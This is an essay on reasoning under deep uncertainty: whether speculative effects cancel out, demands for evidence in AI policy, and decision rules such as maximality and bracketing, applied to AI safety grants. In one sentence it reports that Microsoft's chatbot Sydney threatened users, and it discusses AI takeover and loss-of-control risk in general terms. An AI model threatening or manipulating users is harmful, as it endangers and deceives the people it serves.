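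Claiming that considerations cancel makes it easy to conclude that the work someone already prefers is also the best work for a new goal. Suppose a researcher took up interpretability because it was fascinating and later came to care mostly about preventing an AI catastrophe. The researcher now says that the same work is best for that purpose, because any spillover cancels against benefits that nobody can measure. The new goal ought to have changed something, because even if interpretability is still the best field, the best project within it is unlikely to be the one the researcher already found most fascinating.

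Lewis sees a similar pattern among people who accept that the far future matters most but still favor charities for the global poor. They point out that direct efforts to improve the far future are speculative. The long-run effects of fighting poverty are speculative too, but they tend to stop before comparing the two, which Lewis calls *motivated stopping*.

One check is the order in which people met the arguments. If people who started with the opera rate it best for welfare much more often than people who started with welfare, at least one group is probably biased. But a biased person may still be right, and Lewis thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver. The claim is much less suspect if the researcher says only that interpretability is good for safety, not that it is best. Lewis admits making suspicious arguments for prioritizing global poverty. He couldn't think of good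 examples among people who work on the far future, and suggests that his own bias may be the reason.

### Calls for more evidence

People who want to prevent or delay a decision can say the evidence is too uncertain to act on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes three such statements with the subjects blacked out for readers to guess. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. In a 2024 letter, members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, and complained of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on evidence and science.

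The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used doubt to delay regulation until long after it was needed. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign and later broke with it. Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

A call for more evidence isn't necessarily an evasion, since careful people also make one when the evidence is poor. Casper and colleagues warn against lumping together everyone who does so. In 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas nobody had seen AI cause a catastrophe when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But a good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch.

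The available evidence is also a poor sample of the dangers. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Sydney threatened users.

The other policies a person supports can help show whether their call for more evidence is sincere or a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register their largest models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is also a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, since they supply the missing information. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 process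 measures, and in February 2025 the United Kingdom had only one of them, a government institute for AI.

Companies reply that reporting is a burden and may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that reporting would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded policymakers. So someone who opposes a restriction because too little is known should normally support ways of finding out that impose little burden, and be able to say what result would change their mind. If they also oppose reporting rules because too little is known, their demand for evidence looks like an excuse.

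### Dismissing the risk and excusing the remedy

Both skeptics and supporters of AI safety can use uncertainty to avoid an argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasons. Some speakers dismiss an AI takeover as speculative. Others argue that if the danger is centuries away, people living then will be better placed to deal with it. The second argument depends on a forecast that people can check against AI progress. The first is a much weaker reason to set the risk aside, because a speculative danger can still be likely.

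In *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that estimating the probability of danger from human-level AI is not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate predictions. They advise policymakers to remain noncommittal. But if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can call it negligible either, and a government that changes nothing is still betting that the danger won't arrive before there is evidence of it.

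A skeptic can do better by attacking the reasons for expecting danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI and concludes that, if its challenges succeed, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. This conclusion rests on a lower probability of catastrophe, and readers can dispute each premise of the argument for it.

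Supporters of AI safety have their own version of the evasion. The forum post *Quotes* collects warnings from people who want to reduce AI risk but see how their work could backfire. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving, said in October 2025 that alignment research might give people a false sense of security, or draw developers away from another approach that would have worked. He also worries about takeover both by AI and by the wrong people, and said that such things "tend to offset each other". He meant that reducing one danger can increase another. A supporter of a particular program could easily use the phrase to suggest that its side effects cancel out.

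Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described one such trade-off in an interview. If only a few companies build advanced AI, coordination and regulation are easier, but control of a very powerful technology is concentrated. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

Suppose that limiting AI to a few companies prevents a fifth of the risk of losing control of AI but adds 1 percentage point to the chance that a small group seizes power, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control is 50 percent, the limit lowers the total risk by 10 − 1 = 9 points. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the limit raises the total risk by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 points. The two effects cancel only if the chance is 5 percent, so anyone who says they cancel should be ready to defend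 that figure.

Wei Dai argues that safety teams can make things worse by fixing visible faults. Leaders of a company may hold back a system while they can see something wrong with it, so fixing the visible fault can bring the release forward and leave less time for faults that the leaders don't understand. A team that works on visible faults can answer this by showing, for instance, that the company would have released the system anyway, but not by remarking that every project has some backfire risk.

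### When cancelling is a reasonable shortcut

Nobody can put every decision through six tests. Karnofsky has heard many stories of people who do great safety work but annoy someone important, and he remarked that this might be why we all go extinct. No precisely opposite scenario cancels this one out, and hardly anyone could estimate its probability. But a researcher who weighed it before every email would get little done, and ordinary politeness removes much of the danger.

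More analysis is worthwhile only if

(chance that it changes the choice) × (average gain if it does) > cost of the analysis.

Suppose a funder is considering a $20,000 grant. A study of its side effects would cost $5,000 and has a 10 percent chance of changing the decision, in which case the better decision would be worth $15,000 more. The expected gain is 0.1 × $15,000 = $1,500, so the funder should skip the study. If the grant and the possible gain are a thousand times as large, the expected gain is $1.5 million, and the $5,000 study is well worth paying for. The same is true if the funder makes a thousand small grants of the same kind and one study covers them all. People who fund a whole field or write a law therefore have much less excuse for assuming, without study, that side effects cancel out than someone who stops to help a stranger.

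Ignoring speculative considerations because they seem to cancel out is also easier to justify when people can correct a mistake. A funder can decline to renew a one-year grant if it was wrong to ignore spillover, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them after finding that it was wrong to ignore misuse.

People have to guess the chance that a study would change the decision, and those who like their project will tend to guess low. The funder can check the guess against its past decisions. If a third of its earlier studies led to a different choice, an estimate of 10 percent is probably too low for the next one.

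The shortcut doesn't show that the side effects sum to zero, so the funder should look again if the grant grows or someone else publishes the missing figures. Under the same rule, the funder should stop investigating if no affordable study could change the choice, even when the stakes are enormous. There may be no such study of the value of the very distant future. Stopping then leaves the range of possible values as wide as before, and the funder still has to choose.

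## How to choose when considerations do not cancel

A funder who can't show that the speculative considerations cancel still has to decide about the grant. Suppose it certainly does 5 units of good for people alive now. It will also do later generations either 40 units of good or 40 units of harm, and the funder's credence in the good outcome is the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75. If p is that credence, the expected value of the later effects is

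(p × 40) − ((1 − p) × 40) = 80p − 40,

which runs from −20 to +20. With the sure gain, the grant is worth anywhere from −15 to +25, compared with 0 for refusing.

The table shows the results of applying several rules to this grant and to two variations, one with a sure loss of 5 and one with a sure gain of 25.

| Rule | Sure loss of 5 | Sure gain of 5 | Sure gain of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, with p at 0.5 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
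| Best guess, with p at 0.4 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Maximality: take any option that no other beats under every credence | Either | Either | Pay |
| Bracketing: set aside the effects you can't compare | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Status quo: refuse unless paying is better under every credence | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

### Settling on a best guess

The simplest rule is to pick one value of p and maximize expected value. The grant is worth 80p − 35, so the funder should pay if p is above 0.4375 and refuse if it is below.

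Adam Elga defended precise credences in 2010 with a pair of bets. The first costs $10 if some claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But if your credence in the claim runs from 0.25 to 0.75, each bet's expected value ranges from −$3.75 to $8.75. A permissive rule therefore lets you refuse the first bet and then the second, giving up a free $5. A person with one precise credence can't make this mistake, because the first bet is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and the second at any credence above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. Elga concluded that credences should be precise because he found no acceptable rule for imprecise ones that forbids refusing both bets.

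Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number the funder should choose. His bets pose no problem for someone who settles on 0.5 or someone who settles on 0.4, but the first values the grant at 5 and the second at −3.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that any single number would be arbitrary in such a case. The evidence is poor, nobody knows the relevant frequencies, and the funder has to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of. Averaging over the range of credences doesn't help, because the funder would have to weight each one, and those weights would be just as arbitrary. The evidence from forecasting that supports precise estimates comes from questions that close within months.

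The ends of a range are arbitrary too, but their exact values often matter less. If the funder lowers the bottom of the range from 0.25 to 0.24, the worst case falls from −15 to −15.8 and the grant is still impossible to rank. If the funder instead relies on a best guess, changing it from 0.44 to 0.43 reverses the decision.

### Choosing anything that nothing else beats

*Maximality* permits an option unless some other option is at least as good under every credence and better under at least one. It is the liberal rule that left Mogensen's donor free to choose either nets or the wish, and it also allows the funder to either pay or refuse.

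Maximality permits a great deal. If later effects could be anywhere from −20 to +20, it requires the funder to pay only if the sure gain is at least 20, and forbids paying only if the sure loss is at least 20. The funder may therefore pay for a grant that certainly does 19 units of harm to people alive now, since its total value could be anywhere from −39 to +1. If ten groups apply for grants like the original one, each with its own unrelated effects on later generations, the funder may choose any of the ten or none. Maximality does forbid choosing a grant with the same later effects as the original but a sure gain of only 4, because that grant is worse than the original under every credence.

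Kollin and colleagues reply that a stricter rule would separate what we may choose from what is better. If paying isn't worse than refusing, someone who cares only about consequences has no grounds to forbid paying. Their reply is consistent, but most people would think a rule is mistaken if it permits harm that is certain because there is speculation on both sides.

### The money pump

Maximality also seems to let a trader exploit the funder. Suppose the funder has committed to the grant with a sure gain of 5, and the trader offers to cancel it. Since neither option is better, the funder may agree. The trader then offers the grant with a sure gain of only 4. It is worth anywhere from −16 to +24, so the funder may accept that too. After two permitted swaps, the funder has the same grant with one unit less. The funder can lose 24 units this way before maximality forbids the next swap. Philosophers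 call such a sequence a *money pump* and often use it to argue that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options.

The usual answer is to judge whole plans. Kollin and colleagues adopt a version by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz called *wise choice*. A plan that ends with a sure gain of 4 is worse under every credence than keeping the original grant, so wise choice rules it out. The funder may keep the grant, or cancel it and then stop. The same reasoning rules out refusing both of Elga's bets, because that is $5 worse than taking both.

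The drawback is that the funder's past choices now affect what they may do. A funder who has given up the original grant must reject the inferior one, which a funder who never had the original may accept. Kollin and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since the funder never has to choose an option worse than another still available. But the funder has to remember what they gave up, and an organization whose staff change every few years might not.

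### Bracketing

Many people would fund the grant because the 5 units are certain and the rest is guesswork. *Bracketing* turns this intuition into a rule by setting aside the effects the funder can't compare. Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two versions.

In the *bottom-up* version, the funder takes three steps:

1. For each person or group that the choice affects, compare the two acts under every credence.
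2. Set aside everyone for whom some credences favor one act and some favor the other.
3. Add up the effects on everyone else and choose the act with the better total.

People alive now gain 5 under every credence. Later generations might gain or lose, so the funder sets them aside and pays.

The *top-down* version starts from groups:

1. List every possible group of those affected, including everyone together.
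2. Keep each group for which all the credences agree on how the two acts compare in total.
3. Drop any group that lies inside a larger one on the list.
4. Choose an act if it is at least as good for every remaining group and better for at least one.

The total for everyone ranges from −15 to +25, and the total for later generations alone ranges from −20 to +20, so both groups drop out. That leaves only people alive now, and the funder again pays.

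Kollin and colleagues apply both versions to the choice between giving malaria nets and granting a sick child's wish. In their invented figures, nets are worth 10 units to the child they save, and a wish is worth 1 unit to the child who receives it. Future people lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor gives nets. The total value is therefore 6 for granting the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for giving nets. If the donor sets future people aside, giving nets is better because it is worth 10 units and the wish is worth 1.

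The two versions can disagree. Suppose the grant's later effects fall on the future inhabitants of two countries. One country will gain 10 and the other will lose 20. The funder has no idea which country will gain, and its credence that the first one will ranges from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Effect of paying | If the first country gains | If the second country gains |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | +5 | +5 |
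| First country | +10 | −20 |
| Second country | −20 | +10 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−5** |

Under the bottom-up version, the funder sets each country aside because that country might gain or lose. Only the 5 units remain, so the funder pays, even though the total is certain to be −5. Under the top-down version, the funder starts by considering everyone together, sees a definite loss and refuses. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because of cases like this.

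Both versions of bracketing tend to favor near-term benefits, because we usually know less about how our acts affect the far future. But a funder can't ignore every indirect effect. For example, a campaign against eating meat helps farmed animals but may leave more wild animals living in misery. If the funder can't compare the two effects, bracketing gives no answer, because one counts for the campaign and the other counts against it.

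Bracketing also doesn't automatically favor malaria nets over AI safety. One reader pointed out that AI might soon kill the people who receive the nets. DiGiovanni replied that a donor would still have to show that a particular project lowers that risk in expectation, which he doubts anyone can do, and that it does more good per dollar than the alternatives.

### Why setting aside differs from counting as zero

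A funder who valued all later effects at zero could rank any number of grants by their sure gains. Under bracketing, the ranking can be circular, as in an example from Kollin and colleagues where the later effects depend on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Grant | People alive now | Later generations, if the event happens | Later generations, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
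| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the funder compares A with B, later generations might do better under either, so the funder ignores the effects on them and prefers A, which is better for people alive now. B beats C for the same reason. But later generations get at least 8 units more from C than from A, whatever happens. That outweighs the 2 units people alive now would lose, so C beats A. If the funder counted the later effects as zero, A would beat C.

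In a single choice among the three, Kollin and colleagues would permit any of them but forbid a slightly worse copy of A. In a series of choices, a circular ranking exposes the funder to another money pump. Kollin and colleagues respond by excluding every plan that wise choice forbids and then using bracketing to choose among the rest. They aren't confident that this is the best method, especially when the funder could learn something that changes which effects to set aside.

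### Grouping effects in other ways

DiGiovanni objected to this way of reasoning before he helped develop it formally. A donor might favor nets because they certainly save lives and everything else is unclear. But by grouping the considerations differently, the donor could just as well oppose nets because they make some possible future full of happy people less likely and everything else is unclear.

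The funder's grant has the same problem if we group its effects by outcome instead of by who receives them. The sure gain contributes 5, the possible harm between −30 and −10, and the possible benefit between 10 and 30. The sure gain plus the harm is definitely bad, at between −25 and −5, while the sure gain plus the benefit is definitely good, at between 15 and 35. All three together have no definite sign. The two largest groups with a definite sign therefore favor opposite acts, and the top-down version no longer favors paying.

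The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) argues in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* that effects should be grouped by person. If we help others for their own sake, we should consider how each person's whole life would go under each act, counting every direct and indirect effect, before we add anything up. The funder therefore cannot regroup the effects to get a preferred answer.

Impartial Partially also defends the bottom-up version in cases like the two countries. People alive now would object if the funder refused. Judging by the funder's credences, a future inhabitant of either country would have no reason to prefer one act to the other. Since only people alive now would have a complaint, the funder should pay.

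Impartial Partially borrows a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to show that adding everyone up first can hide something important. The case has infinitely many people, one at every whole number of welfare, positive and negative. If each of them becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at every level, so the overall distribution is the same. We can see that everyone is better off only by comparing each person's welfare before and after the change.

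The case is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but it doesn't justify paying in the example of the two countries. Everyone in Kagan's line gains, whereas in the funder's example one country is certain to lose 20 and the other gains only 10. The funder knows that someone will have the complaint, though not who it will be.

Jesse Clifton, one of the inventors of bracketing, finds the defense compelling but doubts that it will help with real decisions, because our acts affect who is born. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the funder pays and won't exist otherwise. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, paying is definitely better for Alice, but refusing is better for people who would have happy lives only if the funder refuses. There may be enormous numbers of people in each group, and the funder can't compare the totals.

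*Impartial Partially* denies that someone who never exists has any level of welfare, but accepts that a life of terrible suffering is a reason not to create it. If many possible people favor each act and nobody can weigh them, it is correct to have no answer. DiGiovanni agreed, but noted that this weakens the claim that the theory can guide our choices.

Clifton suggests comparing places and times instead of persons. A region of Earth in the distant future might contain one happy person if the funder pays and a different one if the funder refuses. The funder can't tell which act is better for the region, so the funder leaves it out of the comparison. This method gives an answer more often than comparing persons does, but Clifton admits that places don't seem to matter morally the way people do.

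Another commenter imagined an act that gives you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a century, and has unknown effects on the far future. If those effects might compensate the injured person, bracketing seems to require you to take the snack. Impartial Partially replied that we would usually know the injury was bad for that person, and that we have other moral reasons not to leave broken glass. Someone else pointed out that if you have to judge whole lives, you don't know that the snack makes your own life better either. The same doubt applies to the 5 units, which count in the person-centered version only if the funder knows that the grant improves somebody's life as a whole.

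### The sniper's shoulder

A participant in the forum debate proposed a case in which bracketing looks obviously right. Emily, a sniper, is aiming at a terrorist four miles away who is holding a child. The terrorist and the child are equally large targets, and the wind and the Earth's rotation make it impossible to say where the bullet would go. Hitting the terrorist would be worth 1 trillion units, hitting the child −1 trillion, and the harm to Emily's shoulder from firing −1. If Emily has no idea whom the bullet would hit, surely she should spare her shoulder by not firing.

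The participant later lost confidence in this. You could set aside the child and count the terrorist, which favors firing, or set aside the terrorist and count the child, which favors holding fire. Setting aside both and counting only the shoulder feels more natural, but the participant couldn't find an argument for it.

Grouping by place and time supports the natural choice, because the pain occurs in a known place, while the consequences of either death would spread unpredictably through the world. But suppose a crystal ball shows one prison cell in Argentina, which will be empty if Emily fires and full of starving people if she doesn't. Bracketing would favor firing, just because the ball happened to show that cell and not one of the countless other places the shot would affect.

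Much of the example's appeal may also come from readers imagining a symmetry that it is supposed to lack. The participant stipulated that you have no grounds for giving the terrorist and the child equal chances of being hit. Most readers will still picture two targets of the same size and an unpredictable wind, which is nearly a case of precise counterparts. If the chances are equal, the expected value of the shot is −1, and you can decide without bracketing. Many people are also strongly averse to risking a child's life, which would lead them not to shoot even if Emily's shoulder were fine.

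### Rules of thumb

The funder could instead follow a simple rule, such as funding projects with a good record unless someone identifies a specific danger. Thorstad and Mogensen defend such heuristics for everyday decisions. They also criticize imprecise credences because the accompanying choice rules permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that we shouldn't decide what the evidence supports by whether we like the resulting choices.

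One argument for simple rules is that short chains of reasoning have fewer steps that can fail. If each step is 90 percent likely to hold, a one-step argument is 90 percent likely to be right and a ten-step argument only 35 percent. This is a good reason to give elaborate stories less weight, but not to ignore them. A ten-step story worth 20 units if true still contributes about 7, more than the sure gain of 5. DiGiovanni adds that there may be many such stories, including ones nobody has thought of, so together they can matter more than the simple effects.

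A rule based on past success helps the funder with the 5 units because a group's record shows whether it usually delivers useful tests. However, there is no such record for the distant future.

### Learning by acting

More information can settle the choice if it narrows the range enough. A study that raised the bottom of the funder's range from 0.25 to 0.5 would make the grant worth at least 5 at every credence in the range. Narrowing the range to between 0.35 and 0.65 instead would leave the grant worth anywhere from −7 to +17, so the funder would be no closer to a decision.

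Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. The July 2026 essay *The Learning Trap* tests this with simulations. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. The person who entered the essay in the competition for replies to DiGiovanni reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, each agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects are harmful. Each time an agent tries a project, it gets a noisy signal of that project's value. One agent has precise credences. Two others share the same imprecise credences but follow different rules. The "defaulter" takes the safe option unless a project looks good under every credence, and the "free-picker" chooses at random among the options that maximality permits.

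| Agent | Average total over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Precise credences | about 661 |
| Free-picker | about 670 |
| Defaulter | 0 |
| Random choice among projects | near 0 |

The difference between the top two could be due to chance. The defaulter never tried a project in any run. Its credences were too wide to justify acting, and they never narrowed because it never acted. The free-picker started with eleven permitted options, had fewer than two on average by the 100th choice, and ended with one.

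In the second simulation, the agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values and gets no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. This follows from the design, because the guess has no connection to the truth. A funder with slight evidence would do a little better. If the later effects were equally likely to be +40 or −40, and the funder could tell which 52 percent of the time, following that judgment would gain 1.6 units on average.

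The third model concerns entering an unfamiliar field. Staying in a familiar field is worth 1 unit per period. The new field is worth 2 units per period if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, the agent loses 50 units and one period's work, then returns to the familiar field. Over T periods, exploring gains T units if the field is good and costs 51 if it is bad, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a good field is above

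51 / (T + 51).

That threshold is 0.84 for 10 periods, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. If the agent's credences range from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring is therefore better under all of them when there are 500 periods. For the funder's range of 0.25 to 0.75, more than 153 periods is enough. So even if the funder cannot rank two single acts, it can still have good reason to prefer a policy of trying things and adapting.

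In the first of his three replies, DiGiovanni said that he never told anyone to default to inaction, so the failure of someone who does is not an objection to his view. That is fair, but that failure does count against funders who treat refusal as the safe choice whenever they are unsure.

His second reply is that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could change whether an act is good or bad overall. In the third model, a single visit reveals everything that matters. But a funder who pays for safety tests will learn whether developers use them, not how the tests affect people in a thousand years.

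Third, we don't know how much time we have. If T could be anywhere from 50 to 500, the required probability could range from about 0.5 to 0.09, and a funder with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 is undecided again. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years, because they may have no time to use what they learn. The person who submitted the essay answered that practice at short- and medium-term forecasts should improve long-term ones, though the two disagree about how much.

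### Other moral reasons

If impartial concern for consequences does not settle the choice, the funder may have other reasons for choosing. They may have promised the money, or the group may have misled them about its results. DiGiovanni, whose unawareness argument leads to wider ranges than the funder's, falls back on such reasons.

These reasons need some protection from the ranges around them. DiGiovanni's example is kicking a puppy. A shocked bystander might conceivably work harder on AI safety as a result, which might lower or raise the risk of extinction, so someone who goes only by total consequences can't rule the kick out. Suppose you give that outlook a weight of 0.9 and your conscience a weight of 0.1. Your conscience counts the kick as −10, and the effects on everyone else run from −20 to +20. The weighted total is then

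(0.1 × −10) + (0.9 × −20 to +20) = −19 to +17.

Your indecision under one moral outlook has overridden your conscience. DiGiovanni therefore applies bracketing to moral outlooks instead of people. You set aside the outlook under which you can't rank the two acts and follow the one under which you can, so you leave the puppy alone. He thinks this avoids the grouping objection because the line between impartial concern for consequences and other moral reasons is not arbitrary.

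The writer Magnus Vinding wanted DiGiovanni to count relieving the suffering around us among these other reasons. Vinding argued that we would rightly help a stranger in torment without first asking how it affects the whole future. DiGiovanni shares the impulse but finds it hard to justify in this way, because suffering is bad wherever and whenever it happens. The reason to relieve it here is therefore also a reason to care about the suffering that our help might cause elsewhere. A promise differs because it binds the funder to particular people.

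Reasons of this kind can settle whether to keep a promise or hurt an animal, but they are much less useful for choosing between a grant for interpretability research and a grant for safety tests. If both applicants are honest and the funder has promised neither anything, the choice depends on what the grants will do.
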